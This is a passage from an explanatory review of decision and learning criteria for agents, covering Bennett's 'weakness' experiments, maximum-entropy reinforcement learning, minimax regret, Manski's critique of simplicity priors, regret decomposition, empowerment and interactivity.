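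However, the starting point was very low: when outputs were equally common, the network trained with K = 1 scored zero, which means it permitted one output or none. It probably permitted none, because with one attempt and a squared-error loss, a network's best answer is the average of the twelve points. That average is about 0.96 from each point, which is outside the permitted distance. Part of the measured gain in weakness therefore comes from the network learning to produce any recognisable output.

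Greater weakness also didn't always mean better performance. Bennett gave each network eight attempts to match the correct output. When frequencies depended on the input, the success rate rose from 0.320 at K = 1 to 0.711 at K = 8, then fell to 0.649 at K = 32, even though weakness kept rising.

Bennett explains the drop by distinguishing the outputs a model permits from how often it produces them. Suppose one answer is correct 90% of the time and another 10%. By Bennett's formula, a model with two attempts does best to produce the answers in those same proportions. With eight attempts, the best proportions are about 58 to 42, because several attempts at the common answer are usually enough and the rest can go to the rare one. The two models are equally weak, since both permit both answers. But if the model trained for eight attempts gets only two, it succeeds about 81% of the time, compared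 with 91% for the model trained for two.

In Bennett's experiment, the networks trained with K = 32 also had only eight attempts in the test, and they probably spread these over too many rare outputs. All twelve outputs were valid for every input, so the experiment couldn't measure the harm from permitting a wrong output.

### Selecting models by weakness

The second experiment used weakness to choose among trained networks. In each of 30 artificial worlds, Bennett trained 48 networks on data in which the most common output made up about half of the examples and the rarest about 1%. The test used new inputs for which all twelve outputs were equally common.

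One selection method chose the network that did best on data like the training data. The other kept only networks within 3% of that score and ranked them by a formula based mainly on weakness. Success again meant matching the correct output in eight attempts.

The network selected by weakness did better than the other method's choice in 29 of the 30 worlds, with an average success rate of 0.389 compared with 0.317. It permitted about 8.5 outputs per input, compared with 5.8. On data like the training data, it did slightly worse, with a success rate of 0.765 compared with 0.787.

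The test favoured variety by design. A model that ignored its input and picked each of its eight attempts at random from the twelve outputs would succeed with probability 1 − (11/12)⁸, or about 0.50. The networks chosen by either method succeeded less often. Permitting more outputs obviously helps when rare outputs become common, but the result provides little evidence about whether it would help if the same outputs stayed common or some outputs became wrong.

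The weakness method could also examine 256 inputs from the new situation, though not their correct outputs, while the other method could not. Bennett had also adjusted the weakness formula using 24 earlier worlds with the same kind of change. A fairer comparison would have used a method that also allowed for the change, for example by weighting every output equally when scoring networks on the training distribution. Another would have used a method that counted the outputs each network permitted. Weakness is calculated from those counts in this vocabulary, so the experiment can't show that weakness adds anything to counting.

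The networks chosen by weakness had also used about 43% more computation in training on average, measured by K times the number of updates. The weakness method almost always chose networks trained with K = 16, while the other method always chose K = 8. In a later check, Bennett made both methods choose among networks with the same K and the same number of updates. Weakness still did better on average in all 30 worlds, but the gain was only 0.006, about 9% of the original gain.

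This small gain is the better estimate of what selection by weakness adds when training is otherwise equal. The check was limited because each choice was among only four networks and Bennett hadn't planned the check in advance. He also notes that the main experiment used the same 240 draws to choose a network and to estimate its success. Luck in those draws could therefore make a network look both more permissive and more successful.

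### Replication and tests with agents

All of these experiments on weakness are Bennett's own, and none appears to have been independently replicated. Bennett has published code in *Technical Appendices*. An index of the repository lists six releases and no forks (copies that programmers make to work on someone else's code). People can reuse code without forking it, so this is only weak evidence that nobody has built on it.

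Bennett recommends an independent replication of the model-selection experiment, with separate draws for selection and testing, and with K and the amount of training fixed in advance. He has also begun a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but had published no results by August 2026. A larger test like this would show whether the effect extends beyond twelve artificial outputs.

None of the published experiments lets a learner's actions change what it sees next. The arithmetic experiment used randomly chosen examples, and the networks learned from data that didn't depend on their outputs. In the survival worlds, the new requirements arrived regardless of the policy. Researchers have tested other behaviour-based criteria with agents that act. These include maximum entropy, which favours varied actions, but those tests don't measure Bennett's weakness.

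Complete agents would each collect their own history, so comparing them could give a different result from the arithmetic experiment. In the two-button example, if an agent accepts a reward of 0.6, its only correct outputs are left presses, so every correct policy, including the weakest, leads to another left press.

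## What other behaviour-based criteria have been proposed?

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also judges a policy by what the policy does. It rewards the agent for varying its actions, so it would make the agent press the right button quite often, where the weakest correct policy keeps it at the left one. Unlike weakness, it has a long record of tests with agents whose actions determine what they observe.

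### A bonus for varied actions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. The maximum-entropy version adds a bonus for randomness:

J(π) = the expected sum over all steps of [r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s))].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and H is the entropy of the policy in that state. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it takes each of two actions half the time. α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

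For a single choice, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/α). If α is 0.1 and the agent expects 0.6 from the left button and 0.594 from the right, it presses right about 49% of the time. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent expects only about 0.054 from the right button. If it looks one press ahead, it still presses right about once in 240 presses, and one such press can show that the threat is false. But the bonus does not depend on how dangerous an action is, and if *Trap* is true, the same press ends all future reward.

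### Why variety can protect an agent

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. Standard training had produced a policy that used one route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

They also prove a guarantee about changed rewards. In their simplest example, one action pays 2 and another pays 1. An adversary sees the agent's policy and then changes the rewards within a budget. If it cuts the rewards by d₁ and d₂, where a negative cut is a rise, the budget requires

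exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) ≤ exp(ε).

With α = 1 and ε = 1, three policies do as follows:

| Policy | Expected reward before the change | Worst expected reward after it |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Take each action half the time | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Maximum entropy: first action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.31 |

If the policy always takes the first action, the adversary can use almost its whole budget on lowering that action's reward. Against the maximum-entropy policy, the adversary does best by setting both rewards to 1.31, so the agent gets 1.31 whichever action it takes. Eysenbach and Levine prove that a policy's maximum-entropy score equals its worst-case reward over a set of this kind, up to a constant.

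The guarantee for changed dynamics, meaning changes in what actions lead to, is weaker. To get it, the designer must train the agent on a pessimistic reward, which is the logarithm of the original reward plus a bonus for actions with unpredictable results. The resulting score is a lower bound on the worst-case reward. Maximising a lower bound may not find the most robust policy, and computing the pessimistic reward may require a good model of the world. The set of dynamics that the bound covers grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger α protects against a wider set of changes.

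Eysenbach and Levine trained policies for a simulated robot to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the worst way to move the hole. For small shifts, both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and at larger shifts both failed. In a version of the pushing task where the puck jumped during an attempt, only the policy trained with the largest α handled large jumps.

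Adding noise to an ordinary policy did not work as well as training for maximum entropy. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past penalized regions and varied its path only where there was room. An ordinary agent with added noise could get around a new obstacle, but it also strayed into the penalized regions.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, find that entropy bonuses are associated with greater robustness to noisy observations in the control of chaotic systems. They use complexity measures of the learned model to describe this relationship.

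### When varied actions are not enough

An agent can vary every action and still follow roughly the same route. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compared the usual bonus for varied actions with a state-entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for spreading its visits across many states. They trained agents to cross an empty grid and then changed the grid. They repeated the training 25 times.

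The agents with the state-entropy bonus did best when a large wall blocked part of the grid and when the goal moved. With small obstacles scattered everywhere, the agents with the usual bonus did slightly better. The agents with the state-entropy bonus also received some of the usual bonus, so the comparison is between the usual bonus alone and a combination of the two.

The result for large walls seems to conflict with Eysenbach and Levine's barrier experiment, where the usual bonus was enough. The size of the bonus may explain part of the difference. Ashlag and colleagues used the largest bonus that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%, while Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a relatively large α.

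State entropy is also harder to estimate. An agent can visit the most states within a single run by always taking the same long detour, which leaves it as predictable as before. With too few runs per estimate, the state-entropy bonus could do worse than the usual one.

When the dynamics are uncertain, no entropy bonus can exactly match the worst-case reward. Ashlag and colleagues prove this by considering a world in which every state gives the same reward. Changing the dynamics there cannot change the total reward, so the correct adjustment for uncertainty is zero. An entropy bonus does not depend on the rewards, so making them equal does not change it, and it gives the wrong adjustment.

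A bonus for variety can also do harm when success requires precision. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) give an example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. Actions are numbers from −1 to 1, and α is 1. The agent's first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1, and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

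The entropy of a uniform choice over a range of width w is ln w. In the bad state, the agent can use the whole range, which has width 2, so the state is worth about −1 + ln 2, or −0.31. In the good state, it must keep to a range of width 0.2, so that state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.61. The bad state therefore has the higher value under the objective. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular maximum-entropy method, learned to go to the bad state, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Zhang and colleagues' standard alternative, learned to go to the good one.

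They also prove that one can add states of this kind to any decision problem with continuous actions so that the truly best policy stays the same but the maximum-entropy policy becomes as bad as the worst policy. Like the theorem about the dogmatic prior, this result shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common.

Experiments suggest that they do occur. In simulations with five training runs per method, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks. The two methods differ in more than their treatment of entropy, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues also modified SAC to ignore the entropy bonus wherever it strongly distorted the estimated values of actions. The modified version did better than the original with the vehicle and the quadrotor, which is more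 direct evidence that the bonus hurt performance on those tasks.

### Entropy is not weakness

Entropy depends on how a policy spreads its probability, while weakness depends only on which outputs it allows. Suppose one policy takes one of four actions 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Another takes each of two actions half the time and never takes the other two. If every action with positive probability counts as allowed, the first policy has a weakness of 2⁴ − 1 = 15 and the second has a weakness of 3. But the first has an entropy of 0.24 bits and the second has 1 bit, so the two criteria give opposite rankings.

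Maximum-entropy policies give every action some probability, so under the same rule for permission they all tie on weakness, as language models do. *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (Bennett, 2026) goes further and calls weakness undefined for neural-network policies, because they specify a full set of probabilities for every input and leave nothing unspecified. Bennett's later work on generative models avoids the problem by fixing a rule for which outputs count as permitted. So although the peg and puck experiments support varied behaviour, they don't test weakness.

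Like weakness, entropy has the drawback that it depends on how someone divides up the possible outputs. If both buttons yield 0.6, the maximum-entropy agent presses the right button half the time. If we add a second right button that does the same thing, the agent presses one of the right buttons two thirds of the time, although nothing else has changed.

### Choosing the smallest worst shortfall

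Minimax regret needs neither a bonus nor a prior. The agent keeps every hypothesis that fits its history. For each hypothesis, it works out how far an action would fall short of the best one, and it chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. With one press left at the two buttons, the shortfalls are:

| If this program is true | Shortfall of left | Shortfall of right |
|---|---|---|
| *Zero* | 0 | 0.6 |
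| *Same* | 0 | 0 |
| *One* | 0.4 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent presses left. If it can randomize, it does better by pressing right with probability 0.4, which limits its expected shortfall to 0.24 under every program.

Minimax regret favours trying the right button when two or more presses remain. An agent that tries it once and then stays with the better button loses at most 0.6 in total, while an agent that always presses the left button can lose 0.4 per press, or 0.8 over two presses. The calculation does not use program lengths, so a biased programming language cannot prevent the trial the way the dogmatic prior does.

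However, the list of hypotheses matters a great deal. Suppose *Trap* is also on the list and the agent has 100 presses left. The agent could lose 60 by trying the right button immediately, or 40 by never trying it. If it presses left 60 times and then tries the right button, it loses at most 24, because it loses 0.4 on each of the first 60 presses if *One* is true and 0.6 on each of the last 40 if *Trap* is true. The agent learns nothing about the right button during the first 60 presses. It waits only to balance the two possible losses, and then risks a permanent trap.

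The rule is not useful if the list includes every program that fits. For any fixed plan, some program gives no reward from now on if the agent takes the plan's next action, and a reward of 1 per press if it takes the other action. Every fixed plan therefore has the same largest shortfall, which is the maximum possible. Somebody has to shorten the list, and their choice of which programs to keep affects the decision much as a prior would.

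### Is simplicity a good guide to decisions?

The economist Charles Manski objects to using simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit the data. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he asks whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions, and says he knows of no work in the philosophy of science that answers this. He thinks scientists should report what follows from each plausible hypothesis instead of selecting one.

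Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, criticize the use of simplicity in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They call simplicity a vague notion and say they know of no serious reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They accept that simplicity is relevant when algorithms differ in how much computation they need.

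They are mainly concerned with identification problems, which more data of the same kind cannot solve. For example, more than 40% of people in a large American survey do not report their income. Surveying more people doesn't reveal what those who refuse to answer earn. Only a different kind of data, such as administrative records, or an assumption about the missing incomes can help. The untried button is also an identification problem.

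Dominitz and Manski recommend first discarding any dominated action. An action is dominated if some other action never does worse and sometimes does better. If only *Same* and *One* fit, pressing left is dominated, so the agent should press right. If *Zero* also fits, neither button dominates the other. Dominitz and Manski say that in such cases there is no single best rule for choosing, only reasonable ones.

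The objection to selecting one hypothesis applies to minimum description length but not to AIXI, which keeps every program that fits the history. AIXI is still open to the objection to giving simple hypotheses more weight. Its weights must have a finite sum, but that requirement doesn't justify the particular weights it gives to the short programs that usually determine its actions.

Dominitz and Manski's framework has a similar gap, because the decision maker must specify the possible states of the world in advance. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and a short list of hypotheses is a strong assumption. Both works rely on theory and problems such as surveys and medical treatment, so they provide no experimental evidence about learning agents.

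### Merging histories that need different choices

An agent with limited memory cannot store its whole history, so it must treat some histories as the same. It loses reward if the best choice differs between them. In *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, which has not been peer reviewed, Bennett separates this loss from the loss caused by choosing badly.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be red or green. The agent sees the lamp and later bets on whether a button will pay. After red, the button pays with probability 0.9. After green, it pays with probability 0.2, so a bet against it wins with probability 0.8. The agent's memory doesn't record the colour, so it can't tell the two histories apart when it bets.

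Bennett measures regret as the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up. After green, betting that the button will pay wins with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, a regret of 0.75. After red, betting against it wins with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, a regret of about 0.89. Since each colour appears half the time, always betting that the button will pay gives an average regret of 0.375, and always betting against it gives about 0.444. No policy that uses this memory can have an average regret below 0.375.

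If the agent bets only 80% of the time that the button will pay, its average regret is 0.2 × 0.444 + 0.8 × 0.375, or about 0.389. Merging the histories accounts for 0.375 of this, and the poor policy adds the other 0.014. The agent can remove the smaller part by always betting that the button will pay, but to remove the larger part it has to remember the colour.

Bennett proves that this split is exact for any fixed memory and any finite list of histories and bets. For each group of merged histories, the unavoidable part is the smaller of the two possible losses. He acknowledges that this is a weighted form of Bayes error, the lowest error any rule can achieve with the available information.

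A more detailed memory never increases the unavoidable part. Among memories that reduce it to zero, the least detailed ones all group the relevant histories in the same way. For the lamp, such a memory keeps only the colour. This gives a criterion for representing a history, which is to distinguish histories only when they need different choices.

Bennett also restates the result in terms of weakness. He requires a policy to keep only one answer for each group of merged histories, gives each case a weight equal to its contribution to regret, and defines weighted weakness as the total weight of the cases the policy gets right. The policy with the least regret is then the weakest by construction. This doesn't show that the original, unweighted count of completions guides an agent to low regret.

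His main experiments test how well networks classify sequences of observations that their outputs don't influence. Within 100 passes through the training data, one network's regret from merging fell from 0.112 to 0.003, while its regret from poor choices fell from 0.268 to 0.097. From then on, nearly all the regret came from the policy's poor choices. In another experiment, the network design with the least regret from merging was not the most accurate in 35% of trials.

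Bennett also describes preliminary tests of training methods suggested by the decomposition. The tests used four small control tasks, including a maze and a pole-balancing problem, where an agent's actions do affect its data. No method was best on every task.

The decomposition doesn't help with the untried button, because it requires the true probability of each outcome, which the agent doesn't have. Even with a perfect memory, the agent can't tell *Zero*, *Same* and *One* apart.

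### Influence and adaptability

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it will observe. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry about its later observations. If *Same* is true, both buttons give 0.6, so the agent has zero empowerment over the next reward. If *Zero* or *One* is true, the reward reveals which button the agent pressed, so its empowerment is 1 bit. An empowered agent can choose between outcomes, even if one of them is bad.

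Researchers have used empowerment to guide simulated agents, for example in mazes. It can steer an agent away from irreversible mistakes. In *Trap*, pressing the right button reduces empowerment to zero, because both buttons then give 0 forever. A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, presses that button to find out which program is true. But an agent needs a hypothesis about the world before it can calculate empowerment, and higher empowerment doesn't make that hypothesis more likely to be true.

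Interactivity scores how well an agent keeps adapting. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, define it as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where behaviour includes both what the agent observes and what it does, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The second term allows the program to use the agent's past as input. An agent that presses left forever scores close to zero because its future is simple anyway. One that presses at random also scores close to zero because its past doesn't help to predict its future. But if an agent has made 1,000 random presses and then repeats the same sequence, its score is roughly 1,000 bits.

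Interactivity applies shortness to the agent's behaviour instead of to hypotheses about the world. Lewandowski and colleagues use the environment as the reference machine, which settles the choice of language in theory. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, they estimate interactivity by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped.

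The test used agents that observed only their own actions, so the agents' behaviour produced all of their data. Deep linear networks sustained high interactivity, and larger ones reached higher levels, but networks with rectifier units did not sustain it. Because the test contained no outside world, it measured whether agents could keep learning, not whether they could find out which hypothesis about a world is true.

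In the two-button example, the same presses produce nearly the same interactivity whether *Zero* or *One* is true, because the histories differ only in whether a right press shows a 0 or a 1. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity can learn other behaviour, including behaviour that earns reward.
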